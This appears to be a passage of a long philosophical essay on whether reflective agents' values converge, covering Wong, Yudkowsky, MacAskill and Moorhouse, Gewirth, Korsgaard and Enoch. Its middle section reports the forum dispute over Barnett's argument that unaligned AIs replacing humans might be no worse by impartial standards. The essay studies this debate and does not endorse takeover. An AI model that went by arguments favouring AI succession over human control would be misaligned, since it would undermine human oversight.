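David Wong is a relativist, yet he gives a strong argument for expecting human moralities to resemble one another. According to a review of his 2006 book *Natural Moralities* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he starts from the claim that human beings by nature have physical needs, social needs and a need for knowledge, and that a morality that doesn't address them will work badly. People also have motives that range from selfish to altruistic, which Wong regards as products of natural selection. Because self-interest is so strong, he argues, no society can rely on pure altruism, so any adequate morality must include a norm of reciprocity, which requires people to return good for good in some fitting way.

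Grown children in one village might take their parents into their homes, while those in another might move away and pay taxes that support everyone who is old. The villagers may find each other's customs cold or stifling, but both customs give people a way to repay those who raised them. A village where parents gave everything and got nothing back would have trouble persuading anyone to be a parent, so Wong would expect to find few villages like it and many like the first two.

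Wong doesn't expect the first two to merge. According to New Books Network's *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, an introduction to an interview about his 2023 book, he still holds that there is no single true or most justified morality. He compares traditions that give great value to relationships and community with others that emphasise personal autonomy and rights, and argues that relativism best explains the hardest disagreements between them. Both kinds of tradition answer the same need to help people cooperate and to give them coherent motives. He therefore predicts only the limits within which the moralities of all human societies will fall. A subjectivist who loves autonomy can expect future societies to keep reciprocity, but not to prefer her kind of tradition to the other.

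### A common evolutionary design

In a 2008 essay, *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, drew on the work of the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides to give a reason for thinking that human minds are alike. A complicated organ needs many genes that work together, and sexual reproduction shuffles people's genes in every generation. Suppose an emotion needed ten independent genes and half the population carried each of them. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Natural selection would favor each gene only very weakly, because most of its carriers would get no benefit from it. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone already has most of the parts, so by the time it exists, nearly everyone has all of it. People may differ in how easily they become angry, but almost all of them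 are capable of anger.

In 2004 Yudkowsky had already proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to who they wished to be, and had developed further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. This applies idealising subjectivism to a whole species. The proposal depends on the wishes of existing humans overlapping enough to give the AI something to do, but they need not overlap completely. In a world of people like Nora and Tom, the AI would cure everyone's illnesses and might leave the empty planet alone. Nora wanted to fill that planet with bliss, so she would count leaving it empty as an enormous loss.

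The evolutionary argument supports shared mental capacities much better than it supports shared values. The same capacity can produce different results, as when almost all children are born able to learn a language but grow up speaking thousands of different ones. Some of the most universal human motives also set people against each other. Nearly all parents care especially about their own children, and this shared concern brings them into conflict when two of them want the last place at a school. Hume saw this problem and avoided it by relying only on the humane part of human nature, which he admitted might be the weaker part.

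### How much present agreement can show

A defender of shared concerns can use each of these ideas to make up for a weakness in another. Humane feeling gives people something in common to care about but may be too faint to make them act, and discontented groups can supply the missing pressure. Shared needs make it likely that similar norms will survive in different places, and a common evolutionary design explains why this should happen even in cultures that have never met. Many remaining disagreements rest on factual mistakes. It can then seem that humans already agree about most of what matters and only have to think a little harder to agree about the rest.

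MacAskill and Moorhouse give four reasons for thinking that present agreement supports only very limited convergence. One is that people agree mainly about things like health, wealth and autonomy, which are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of these, people will turn to what they value for its own sake, and technology will let them pursue it much more precisely. A life designed for the most pleasant experience might become a state of undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. Someone who thinks a life goes well when preferences are satisfied might judge that each change making such a life more pleasant also made it worse.

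The defender can reply that much human agreement is about ends. People want their children to be happy and their own pain to stop, and they don't want these things for the sake of something else. Most people also care both about enjoying themselves and about getting what they want. They would refuse both featureless bliss and a life of satisfied but joyless ambition, so they might go on agreeing long after the hedonist and her opponent had stopped. This is a good reply if people keep their mixed values when they reflect. But Smith's demand for more unified desires could push ordinary people towards the extremes, as it might have pushed Nora and Tom. Even people who keep the mixture can disagree about the proportions, and facts and logic may not settle that disagreement.

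Another reason for doubt is that people have strong incentives to conform. Someone with very unusual moral views risks losing friends and trading partners, and a group that holds them may face coercion, as the Mormons did over polygamy. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that many countries gave up slavery and the slave trade because Britain pressed them to, and that Germany and Japan embraced democratic values after the Second World War.

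The defender can ask why some imposed values last. Germany and Japan kept their democracies after the occupations ended, perhaps because democracy served interests their people already had. On that view, foreigners forced them to try democracy and they found they liked it, much as Lonnie would have liked the water if someone had made him drink it. But people who grow up under almost any lasting system tend to approve of it, so their approval is weak evidence of what they would have chosen. Agreement between societies that had little influence on each other would be better evidence, and cross-cultural research has looked for it.

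MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot must still be near each other, whatever directions they take. If they walk a hundred miles, a difference of only five degrees will put them nearly nine miles apart. By this analogy, today's moral agreement is mostly evidence that nobody has reflected very much.

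But the comparison assumes flat ground. If both walkers were in a valley and preferred to go downhill, they might be closer after a hundred miles than after one. A defender of convergence can say that human nature has a similar effect on reflection. Whatever theory a person adopts, her own pain will still hurt and her friends' troubles will still upset her, so she will have some reason to reconsider the theory whenever following it means ignoring these things. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe reflection as an at least partially random walk, so the dispute is about how strongly these shared concerns guide it, and the amount of reflection alone cannot settle that.

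A better argument against convergence is that future people may use technology to alter themselves. Some might remain human, while others enhance themselves or upload their minds to computers and then alter those minds in many different ways. They might also take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities. People would then be changing while they reflected on their values, so Hume's condition that the human heart keep its present elements would no longer hold. They might use their shared human concerns to choose the first alteration, but it would make them slightly different people by the time they chose the second.

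The remaining objection is that even extensive agreement eventually ends. Suppose two groups list the improvements they want to make to the world in order of urgency. Both lists start with curing the diseases that are easy to cure, followed by ending extreme poverty. The groups might work together for centuries before their lists diverge, and following one group's list from then on would mean giving up nearly everything the other group hoped for. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people don't yet agree on many of the questions that could decide the value of the future, because they have no views on them at all.

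A defender might welcome that last point, since people who have no opinion about how many beings should live in distant galaxies don't have to give one up, though they also have nothing to guide them towards the same answer. A stronger reply is that the concerns at the top of the list may matter most. If a subjectivist's values are nearly satisfied once everyone is healthy, free and reasonably happy, she can lose every later dispute and still think the future went well. Shared concerns don't help her much if she holds a linear view, on which value keeps growing in proportion to the resources devoted to it. Everything on Earth is then a tiny part of what is at stake, and almost all of what is at stake depends on the later disputes. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the agreement she would need to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

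### Agreement among humans only

Many people hold a middle position, which fits the arguments above well: humans would agree with one another after reflection, but aliens and AI systems would not agree with them. Yudkowsky expects humans to be alike because genes spread through a species as its members breed with one another, which is no reason to expect aliens to be like us. A mind that could make copies of itself and trust them completely might not need Wong's norm of reciprocity. Hume and Railton both made their claims explicitly about human beings. An idealising subjectivist might also reason that her values after long reflection will have developed from human feelings and a human upbringing, so other people who reflect carefully seem more likely than an AI to reach similar values.

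Forethought sets this scenario, in which humans converge but other beings do not, between two others. In the first, beings with different preferences hardly ever converge on the same values, even under good conditions. In the other, a reasonably large share of humans, aliens and AIs converge. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the middle scenario is less plausible than either. They think shared human preferences are too imprecise to lead different people to the few futures that, on their assumption, achieve most of the possible value. Something in the world itself would have to lead them there. The arguments for one moral view might be much stronger than the arguments for the others, or a good experience might incline whoever has it to believe that it is good. But a strong argument should be strong for an alien too. Without something of this kind, humans would diverge, and there is no obvious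 reason why it would make only humans converge.

They also mention variants that replace "humans" with a person's compatriots or with followers of the same religion. These variants make the middle position look less natural. Compatriots usually share more than two randomly chosen humans do, so anyone who thinks a shared background is enough has to explain why all humans share enough of one, not just members of a smaller group.

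The argument has two gaps. First, it assumes that the target is very narrow, and a subjectivist who would be content with a wide range of futures can reject that assumption about her own values. Shared preferences might then be precise enough. Second, something in the world could attract some minds and leave others unmoved. If people learn that bliss is good by feeling it, an AI that feels nothing can't learn it that way, however intelligent it is. Humans might then converge because of a real feature of experience, while such AIs would not. The division still wouldn't be between species, since any alien capable of bliss could learn this too.

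The middle position is a prediction, though it is easily confused with a preference for human beings as such. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view, on which great futures resemble our own and have recognisably human values. To people who hold this view, a future in which AI successors made the decisions might seem empty, even if it involved a great deal of moral reflection and nothing that humans would find offensive. Others think that a great future would have to be radically different from humanity today, perhaps with different kinds of beings in charge. Someone who wants humans in charge for their own sake does not need to predict what AIs would value, because she would object to their rule even if they agreed with her about everything else.

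### The dispute over Barnett's post

Matthew Barnett (2024) challenged this preference for humans in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He asks how bad it would be, for a total utilitarian who wants the universe to contain many happy beings, if unaligned AIs, meaning those that do not share human preferences, replaced humans. He finds no clear reason to think it would be worse. Few humans are total utilitarians, and many want things that total utilitarians may oppose, such as leaving wild habitats alone. AIs that learn from human writing will probably pick up human moral concepts. Barnett sees no more moral worth in a human's desire for a luxury watch than in an AI's desire to make a paperclip, even if the AI's goal looks arbitrary to us, and either might feel satisfaction at succeeding. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of his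 brief posts, he calls the attempt to privilege human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial moral perspective.

One critic commented on the 2024 post that he cared about whatever he would think good after long and careful reflection. He expected thoughtful humans to move substantially towards his own views, and expected less of this from AIs, because current training might give them odd and very specific values. He guessed that, by his standards, the future would keep 5% to 20% of its value if it were handed to other humans, and 1% to 5% if it were handed to unaligned AIs. He gave no calculation for these guesses, but someone who shares them can prefer human control without expecting humans to agree completely.

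Barnett asked what about the human species made the critic willing to defer to other humans. If reflection leads different minds to the same ethical views, it might lead AIs to those views as well, and the critic should be willing to let AIs do the reflecting. If there are many ways to reflect and they lead to different views, he has little reason to trust other humans either. MacAskill and Moorhouse posed a similar dilemma the following year.

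A second critic answered with a toy model. Suppose there are a million sets of values that someone with human moral concepts could hold, and present-day humans hold a thousand of them, including the critic's own. If humans stay in control and every set they hold counts equally, his values get a thousandth of the weight. Now suppose AIs take over, holding *S* sets drawn at random from the million. The chance that his set is among them is *S* in a million, and if it is, it gets 1/*S* of the weight. Multiplying the two cancels *S*, so his values get an expected weight of one millionth. In the model, human control therefore gives his values a thousand times as much expected weight as AI control, just because humans already hold his values and a random draw would give up that advantage.

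The model already assumes that AIs would share human moral concepts, so that part of Barnett's case does not affect the result. His case depends on his further claim that AIs' preferences will resemble those in the human writing they learn from, in which case the draw would not be random. How far humans outperform AIs in the model depends almost entirely on whether he is right, and neither side had evidence that could settle it.

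Barnett also pointed out that today's humans will die and people with different values will replace them. He argued that anyone who trusts the next generation simply because it will be human seems to assume that moral values are innate, which would be a bold claim. He thought it more reasonable to appeal to the long record of how human values change. But utilitarianism hardly existed five hundred or a thousand years ago, which suggested to him that it may be fragile among humans too. The second critic said that his view didn't require values to be innate. He expected to share more of his background with future humans than with unaligned AIs, and therefore thought that future humans' values would be closer to his. He also suspected that humans become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy. Barnett replied that sophisticated AIs would probably feel pleasure and pain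 as well.

When Barnett brought up genetically engineered humans and people uploaded to computers, the same critic said that both seemed broadly fine to him because he still expected their values to be close to his. Since an uploaded person has no human body, he was evidently using species only as a rough sign of who would share his values. A subjectivist has good reason to do the same as long as she has no better sign. It would sometimes mislead her, and the critic agreed that future humans could also have values unlike his, for example if they came to believe that war was the only source of glory and that they had a duty to enslave their enemies.

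## The argument from Kantian reason

If people agree on values only because they share human feelings and a human upbringing, a subjectivist has no reason to expect agreement from minds that lack both. Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant offer her more hope. They start from something any agent has to accept, whatever it wants, such as that it acts for purposes or needs reasons for what it does. They then try to show that accepting this commits the agent to concern for others. If they are right, an alien that respected nobody would contradict itself as much as a human who did.

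These arguments suit a subjectivist because they begin with what an agent accepts from her own point of view. If one of them worked, careful reflection would lead every agent to at least one shared value. Smith's later constitutivism has a similar aim. Kant tried to show that the moral law binds every rational being. Christine Korsgaard thinks the best account of his case combines elements of two different arguments. She and others have also developed arguments that don't depend on interpreting Kant correctly.

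### Gewirth's derivation

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth set out his argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). The steps below summarize it roughly and are adapted from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*. The "I" in each step is the agent.

1. I act for a purpose that I have chosen.
2. I regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth achieving.
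3. I need freedom and well-being to succeed in my purposes, whatever they are, so freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
4. I must have freedom and well-being.
5. Other people ought not to interfere with my having them.
6. I have a right to freedom and well-being.
7. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes I want to fulfil.
8. Every agent with purposes has a right to freedom and well-being.

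Step 2 doesn't require moral approval. A burglar thinks that breaking into a house is worth doing, since he chooses to do it. In step 3, freedom means controlling one's behaviour by one's own informed and unforced choice. Well-being starts with life, health, food and shelter. It also includes whatever preserves an agent's ability to achieve her aims, such as other people not robbing her or breaking their promises to her, and whatever increases that ability, such as education and wealth.

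Gewirth argues that an agent has to claim rights, given other judgements that she cannot avoid making. He does not infer the rights directly from her agency. She may never put any of this into words, and Gewirth describes the judgements as implicit in a passage that Toddington quotes. Strictly speaking, then, his conclusion is that every rational agent must believe in these rights. He thought this was enough, because nobody could have a better reason to follow a principle than being unable to deny it consistently. It would also be enough for a subjectivist, who wants to know what other agents would accept on reflection.

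In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth defines a moral judgement as one whose maker is concerned to uphold other people's interests as well as his own. By this definition, step 6 is only prudential, because the agent is looking after herself, and step 8 is the first moral step. Gewirth calls the result the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires an agent to respect the freedom and well-being of everyone her actions affect, as well as her own. It also requires her to help people who cannot secure these goods for themselves, if she can do so without a comparable loss to herself.

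### Needing something and having a right to it

The steps up to 4 are fairly easy to accept. Step 5 is harder because it concerns what other people ought to do. A course handout from Pomona College (2021) reconstructs Gewirth's reasoning as a proof by contradiction. Suppose it is false that other people ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being. Then they may interfere, and it is permissible for me to end up without these goods. But I have already said that I must have them, so I must reject the supposition.

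This argument seems to use "must" in one sense and "permissible" in another. A chess player who needs her queen to win will do all she can to protect it, but she can say without contradiction that she must keep it and that it is permissible for her opponent to take it. If an agent's need for freedom is like this, she can fight anyone who threatens it without thinking that they ought to leave her alone.

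A follower of Gewirth can reply that the chess player could lose the game and do something else, whereas someone who loses all her freedom and well-being can't pursue anything. Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), denies that this matters. He thinks that needing something, however badly, is different from having a right to it, and that only a right implies that others ought not to interfere. He adds that rights depend on social rules that some societies have never had. Claiming a right in one of them would be like presenting a cheque in a society without money.

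Bernard Williams accepts more of the argument in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He agrees that an agent needs freedom and does not want others to interfere with it. If she were making rules for everyone, she would not make one that allowed them to interfere with her. But he argues that being an agent does not require her to make rules for everyone. She can defend herself without permitting or forbidding anything.

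Williams also explains why Kantians might overlook this. Someone who asks what is true is looking for an answer that other careful inquirers could accept too. But when she asks what to do, she can stand back from her desires and examine them while still having them, and her question doesn't commit her to an answer that fits with everyone else's. If Williams is right, people could reason perfectly well about what to do and remain in conflict.

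Gewirth's most persistent defender is Deryck Beyleveld, whose book (1991) reconstructs the argument and classifies the criticisms of it. He blames most of the resistance on misunderstandings of Gewirth's method. For example, James Sterba thought that if every agent had a prudential right to freedom, each ought to protect her own freedom, but none would have to leave anyone else's alone. Beyleveld replied that Sterba had misconstrued what a prudential right is, because Gewirth's agent makes a demand about what other people do, though she makes it for her own sake. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (Bauhn 2024) endorses this reply.

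This also partly answers MacIntyre. If the agent only makes a demand from her own point of view, she isn't trying to derive a right from the mere fact that she needs something, and she could make the demand in a society that had no word for rights. But this weakens the "ought". If "others ought not to interfere" just means "I insist, for my own sake, that they don't", nearly every agent will say it, and we can grant Gewirth step 5. Generalising it, though, shows only that every agent insists on the same thing for her own sake. To reach the moral right in step 8, Gewirth needs an "ought" that others have some reason to obey, and the contradiction in the handout doesn't establish one.

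### From one agent's right to everyone's

Gewirth also has to show why an agent cannot claim the right only for herself. If she says she has it because she is American, she must admit that she would lack it if she weren't, even though she would need freedom and well-being just as much. The same is true of any other feature, so the only ground she can consistently give is that she is an agent with purposes, and every other agent can give that ground too.

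Many philosophers have thought this proves too little. Adina Schwartz objected that an agent could think it prudent for everyone to demand these rights and still find it rational to refuse them to everyone else. R. M. Hare argued that what other people prudentially ought to do depends on their own interests, not the agent's. Gewirth replied that Hare had put "prudentially" in the wrong place. The agent is speaking prudentially, with her own interests in view, when she says that others ought to leave her alone. She isn't claiming that doing so would serve their interests.

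Bauhn tries to close the gap with a richer idea of prudence. Gewirth's agent claims a right only to what she would need whatever her purposes were, so she doesn't claim a right to a personal trainer, even if she needs one to climb the Matterhorn. Bauhn thinks she limits her claims in this way because she plans for her whole life and knows her purposes may change. A prudent person therefore comes to think of herself as a "generic agent", who wants to succeed in her actions in general. He argues that she is then logically committed to granting every other agent the same rights. He admits that an interest in other people's goals would not be enough by itself, because she might use it to manipulate them.

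The part of the argument about the agent's own life is convincing. A young woman who doesn't know what she will want at seventy has good reason to save money, because money will be useful for almost anything. But she can do this without wanting anyone else to have money in old age. Likewise, an agent can want to have the goods that every agent needs without wanting every agent to have them. Bauhn's generic agent seems to care about agents as such, whereas a prudent person need only care about having these goods herself.

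If this is right, all rational agents might accept that each of them has the same reason to protect herself. They would then keep fighting even though they agreed completely about their situation.

### What a reflective mind has to value

Korsgaard makes a similar criticism of Gewirth. She argues that consistency may force me to admit that your humanity matters to you as mine does to me, but that it doesn't make your humanity matter to me. She develops an alternative in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Beyleveld replies in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation* that Gewirth never assumed that reasons were private in this way, and that Korsgaard's alternative is misdirected and unnecessary.

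Korsgaard's argument begins with self-consciousness. She thinks a lower animal acts on its desires, whereas a human being can notice that she wants something, step back, and ask whether the desire gives her a reason to act. Another desire can't settle the question, because she can step back from that one too. She needs a principle that she accepts as her own. So far, any principle would do. If she always acts on the desire of the moment, she behaves like what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls a wanton. If her principle covers the interests of her whole life, she is a kind of egoist. She follows the moral law only if her principle covers all rational beings. Korsgaard admits that the argument up to this point does not show that anyone must be moral.

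The agent chooses among these principles on the basis of her "practical identity", a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. She might think of herself as a mother, a Catholic or a doctor, and each identity gives her reasons. Brown (2013) retells Korsgaard's example of a graduate student who gives elaborate reasons for taking an advanced calculus course, until a fellow student mentions that the department requires it. For Korsgaard, the requirement is his reason, because he thinks of himself as a student.

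A person can give up any of these identities, for example by leaving the department or losing her faith. But she can't give up all of them, or she would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Korsgaard thinks we need some identity because we are human, meaning reflective animals that need reasons to act. Anyone who treats her particular identities as sources of reasons must therefore value her own humanity, since those identities matter only because she needs them. According to *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, Korsgaard holds that we all value the identity of a potential citizen in a kingdom of ends, rather than freedom in itself. A kingdom of ends is Kant's name for a community of rational beings who live under laws they could all accept.

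Critics have questioned the role of identity at almost every stage. Brown quotes Allan Gibbard, who imagines a reflective person stopping to look at a picture. To be consistent, she needs some general rationale that she doesn't reject, but Gibbard doubts that she has to identify with it in more than a very thin sense. Downing quotes G. A. Cohen, who says that he could give nothing to distant dying people and remain entirely himself. He would feel bad, and might even think that such selfishness was typical of him.

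The argument also doesn't show that an agent who needs her humanity must value it for its own sake. A monarch can make people knights without being a knight, so the source of a thing's value need not have that same value itself. Korsgaard would say that an agent can't treat her reasons as important while being indifferent to their source, but perhaps an agent can. For example, a devoted gardener might say that his roses matter and that his need to care about something is just a fact about him.

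### Reasons that people share

Even if Korsgaard is right so far, she has shown only that each agent must value her own humanity. To extend this to other people's humanity, she argues that reasons are public, meaning that by their nature people can share them. She takes the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that nobody could have a language that no one else could, even in principle, understand. A word has a meaning only if using it correctly is different from merely thinking that one has. Korsgaard thinks that reasons likewise involve a standard that a person can fail to meet, and that whatever binds one person to that standard must be able to bind others.

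She supports this with two everyday examples. If someone calls your name in the street, you can walk on, but not quite as you did before, because you would now be ignoring them. When a student asks to see a teacher and they settle on three o'clock tomorrow, they seem to reason together towards a single decision, rather than each consulting their private interests and announcing results that happen to match.

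In Korsgaard's central case, you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. She says you would resent it as well as dislike it, and would think your tormentor had an obligation to stop. That obligation would come from your being a person, and the stranger is a person too, so you have the same obligation to him. You could escape this only by hearing his words as noise, which is impossible if you know the language.

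But you can understand someone's reason without sharing it. An officer who decodes an enemy message knows what it orders the enemy's troops to do, and why, but that gives him no reason to help them. Brown makes a similar objection. He accepts that hearing his name forces him to acknowledge the speaker, but not that the speaker can make himself an end for Brown merely by speaking. The appeal to resentment is stronger, since most people who think about being tormented feel that the tormentor owes them something, but it works only on people who feel this way. Someone who would fight off a tormentor without thinking the tormentor was doing wrong hasn't made the claim that Korsgaard wants him to generalise.

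### The Mafioso

Cohen's best-known objection, in his commentary published with Korsgaard's lectures, concerns an idealised member of the Mafia. This Mafioso lives by a code of strength and honour, and doesn't believe in keeping promises just because they are promises or relieving suffering just because it is suffering. When the code requires something hideous and he is tempted to run away, he steels himself, because he couldn't live with himself if he failed. He reflects, has a practical identity and holds himself to a law. If this creates an obligation, he seems obliged to commit murder.

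Korsgaard accepts part of this. In her reply she says that the Mafioso is in a real sense bound by his code, since what he endorses on reflection gives him obligations. But she also thinks he has a deeper obligation to give up the role. On her account, reflection has its own rule, which is to continue until one reaches an answer that leaves no further question, and he is still a Mafioso because he stopped too soon. If he asked why it matters to be strong and honourable, he would find that it matters only because his humanity does, and this would commit him to valuing everyone's humanity.

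Mitchell-Yellin (2016), in *Deep Reflection*, defends this answer, and argues that critics have overlooked how inadequate reflection helps to explain immoral action. He applies the same point to J. David Velleman, who had argued that her view gives up the traditional Kantian claim that immorality is always irrational. But the reply works only if her earlier arguments do. If the Mafioso can value his honour without valuing humanity, or his own humanity without valuing his victim's, then further reflection won't reform him. It might even make him a more consistent Mafioso. (Sharon Street's Humean view, on which the standards for a person's reasons come from that person's own judgements, as Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, explains, allows for exactly this.)

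Walden (2011) offers a different defence in *One and the Same Reason*. He thinks Korsgaard neglects the importance of reflection having no limit. If reason only checks a person's attitudes against a fixed set of other attitudes, he says, different people can pass the test in different ways, and different notions of the right and the good may hold for them. He therefore argues that reason requires us to test our judgements from ever more perspectives, and that disagreement from any of them gives us some reason to reconsider. On this account the Mafioso can't stop reflecting once his own attitudes fit together, because his victims' perspectives count too. If he asks why they count, Walden has to answer that reasoning simply involves considering them. Walden also regards complete agreement as an ideal that nobody can reach, even in principle. A subjectivist who accepted his view could expect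 reflective agents to keep revising their values in response to one another, but not to ever finish.

### Starting from the agent's own ends

Julia Markovits's *Moral Reason* (2014) is most directly relevant to subjectivists. She defends internalism about reasons, the view that a person's reasons for action depend on the ends they already have and on what consistency and coherence require given those ends. (Internalism about moral judgement is a different thesis.) Markovits argues that even a contented villain has reason to reform, although internalism about reasons usually seems to imply otherwise. Her reason is that anyone with ends of their own is rationally committed to valuing humanity, in other people as well as in themselves.

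Suppose Irena spends her evenings restoring old clocks, and asks why this is worth doing. She may say that the clocks are beautiful, but many beautiful things don't interest her, and she accepts that she would have little reason to restore them if she didn't care about doing so. It seems worth doing because it matters to her. But this would be a poor justification if she didn't matter, so she has to think of herself as someone whose ends are worth pursuing. Her neighbour cares just as much about his pigeons. If her caring gives her ends their worth, it would be arbitrary to deny that his caring does the same for his ends, since the only difference is whose caring it is. So she ought to give his ends some weight and, above all, to value him.

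Unlike Korsgaard's argument about public reasons, this one requires no theory of language. It relies only on the kind of coherence that an idealising subjectivist already thinks people should aim for. If it works, the idealising process itself would lead people to care about one another, however selfish they were to begin with.

One reply a subjectivist can give is that restoring clocks is worthwhile relative to Irena, and keeping pigeons is worthwhile relative to the neighbour. This doesn't treat Irena as special, and neither of them has to care about the other's hobby. Markovits's argument works only if Irena thinks her ends are worth pursuing in a sense that other people should recognise, and subjectivists deny that there is any such sense.

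The other way to resist the argument is to deny that people regard their own caring as the source of value. Clocks are a hobby, but someone who wants to protect an ancient forest will usually say that it should survive even if she stops caring about it. When she asks herself why it matters, her reasons are about the forest, not about her caring. Markovits can reply that it is hard to explain why a forest should matter if it doesn't matter to anyone. That may be right, but the forest's defender can disagree without being inconsistent.

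### Why care about being an agent?

David Enoch's "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) raises a more general problem for constitutivists such as Korsgaard. Suppose they prove that every agent, simply by acting, aims at something that requires her to be moral. A sceptic might answer that he is a "shmagent", who forms plans and carries them out much as agents do but lacks this aim and so isn't an agent. He might then ask why he should care about being an agent rather than a shmagent.

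Games show why the question is fair. Playing chess involves trying to checkmate one's opponent, so a chess player who doesn't try has gone wrong. But someone who moves the pieces around to make a pretty pattern has gone wrong only if she had some reason to play chess. Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. Until we know that there is a reason to be an agent, we can't work out what we ought to do from facts about what agency involves. If constitutivists say there is such a reason, it can't come from agency alone, which was supposed to be the source of all reasons.

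Luca Ferrero replied in "Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency" (2009) that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, people take up and abandon chess, like every other activity, as agents, so agency includes all other activities. Second, no one can step outside agency to judge it. A sceptic who asks whether he has reason to be an agent is weighing reasons, which is already something agents do. He could stop being an agent by dying or falling into a coma, but then he couldn't ask his question.

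Enoch had anticipated part of this, and he returned to it in "Shmagency Revisited" (2011). Even if somebody forced us to play chess all our lives, we might have no reason to try to win, so being unable to escape an activity doesn't give us a reason to do it well. He also denied that the objection needs a real shmagent to state it. We can ask ourselves whether the aims we can't help having deserve our allegiance, and the sceptic is a way of presenting that question.

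This dispute matters less for predicting the future than for moral authority. If every agent had an inescapable aim that led it to respect others, a subjectivist could count on that aim even if nobody had a reason to have it, just as she can count on people to get hungry. But the aims that Ferrero can plausibly call inescapable are modest, such as considering reasons and choosing between options. Anyone who asks a question must do something of this sort, but it is much harder to believe that everyone who asks a question values humanity. A constitutivist could reserve the word "agent" for beings that do, but the subjectivist's problem would remain, because a civilisation of clever and ruthless shmagents could still plan, trade, build fleets and take over a galaxy.

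### Limits on conduct and rankings of futures

If all these objections fail and some Kantian argument shows that every reflective agent must respect every other, the subjectivist would gain a great deal. Agents who followed the argument would not conquer, enslave or deceive her descendants, and if Gewirth is right they would also help those who couldn't secure food or freedom for themselves. The result would hold beyond our species. Korsgaard thinks that alien scientists would face the same general problem of what to believe and what to do, and that there would be "a kind of convergence" if we could see their conceptions of the good as solutions to it. Some agents might ignore the argument, since even rational creatures don't always do what they have reason to do. But on Gewirth's view anyone fully rational would be motivated to follow it.

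The argument would still leave much undecided. For example, two people could disagree about what to do with an empty region of space containing a thousand stars. Leila wants to build habitats around the stars and settle as many happy people there as the region can support. Piet wants to leave it as wilderness forever. Both accept all of Gewirth's and Korsgaard's arguments. Neither would lie, steal or use force to get the region, and both would respect any earlier claim to it. Everyone elsewhere already has freedom, health and a good education, so neither is neglecting people who need help.

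The Kantian principles allow both plans. There is nobody in the region to interfere with. Leila can will that everyone should settle empty regions, and Piet can will that everyone should leave them alone, without contradiction. Gewirth's principle does protect people who don't yet exist, if we can expect them to become agents. It would forbid Leila to create a population of slaves, for example. But if Piet gets his way, her settlers will never exist, so he will have violated nobody's rights.

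Leila and Piet do have to respect each other, which rules out seizing the region while the other isn't looking. Walden thinks that agency commits us to negotiating with other agents, so perhaps Leila and Piet should bargain and take five hundred stars each. This would be fair, but each would still regret what became of the other's half, like Nora and Tom with their planet.

However, a limit on conduct only separates allowed actions from forbidden ones. Two people can agree completely on the limit and still rank the allowed actions in opposite orders. When many agents are crowded together, respect for rights rules out most of the worst options. But most of the universe is empty as far as we know, and there the allowed actions include almost everything that Leila and Piet care about.

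A Gewirthian might look for more guidance in the part of well-being that consists of expanding what people can do. Since nobody has all the wealth or knowledge they could use, perhaps everyone has a claim on the thousand stars. But if each person received an equal share, each would still have to decide what to do with it, which is the question Leila and Piet started with.

A more ambitious Kantian could argue that valuing humanity means wanting more of it, which would favor Leila's plan. Piet can reply that he values his friends by caring about them and treating them well, without wanting as many friends as possible, and that valuing humanity is similar. Gewirth's and Korsgaard's arguments don't show that he is wrong, since they concern how agents must treat one another, not how many agents there should be. Korsgaard says that she will say little about the content of our obligations, and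 that she isn't claiming that all obligations are moral.

How much this should reassure a subjectivist depends on what she wants from the future. If she mainly wants people to be safe, free and able to run their own lives, she would get most of what she wants if the Kantian argument succeeded, and she might not mind much what happened to the thousand stars. If she holds a linear view like Leila's, nearly everything would still depend on whether the other agents shared her ranking.

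## The subjectivist case that values stay apart

If the philosopher Sharon Street is right, Leila and Piet could both reason perfectly about the thousand stars and never agree. Her view, Humean constructivism, is that something is a reason for an agent only if the judgement that it is one survives scrutiny from the standpoint of that agent's other judgements about reasons. Such scrutiny can expose a judgement that rests on a false belief or conflicts with the others, but it can't give an agent values that nothing in her existing outlook supports. In *Coming to Terms with Contingency*, Street (2012) accepts that this makes our relationship with morality contingent. People who care about others have moral reasons because they happened to start with values that lead to those reasons, and a creature that started with different values might have no moral reasons.

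Evolution gives some support to the claim that values would stay apart. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs he finds there, because their mothers will then mate with him sooner. An intelligent species descended from such animals might think it a duty to kill stepchildren, and its philosophers might find it hard to imagine that anyone disagreed. Street argued in 2006 that natural selection shaped human values too, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they matched values that hold regardless of anyone's attitudes. The blogger exapologist, in *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*, finds this plausible and thinks that once selection has given a species its basic evaluative judgements, they provide reasons that apply to all its members. That would suit a subjectivist who wanted to rely on other humans but not on aliens. Street's own view makes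 reasons depend on each agent's standpoint, so it doesn't guarantee that all humans share the same reasons.

### The man who ignores Tuesdays

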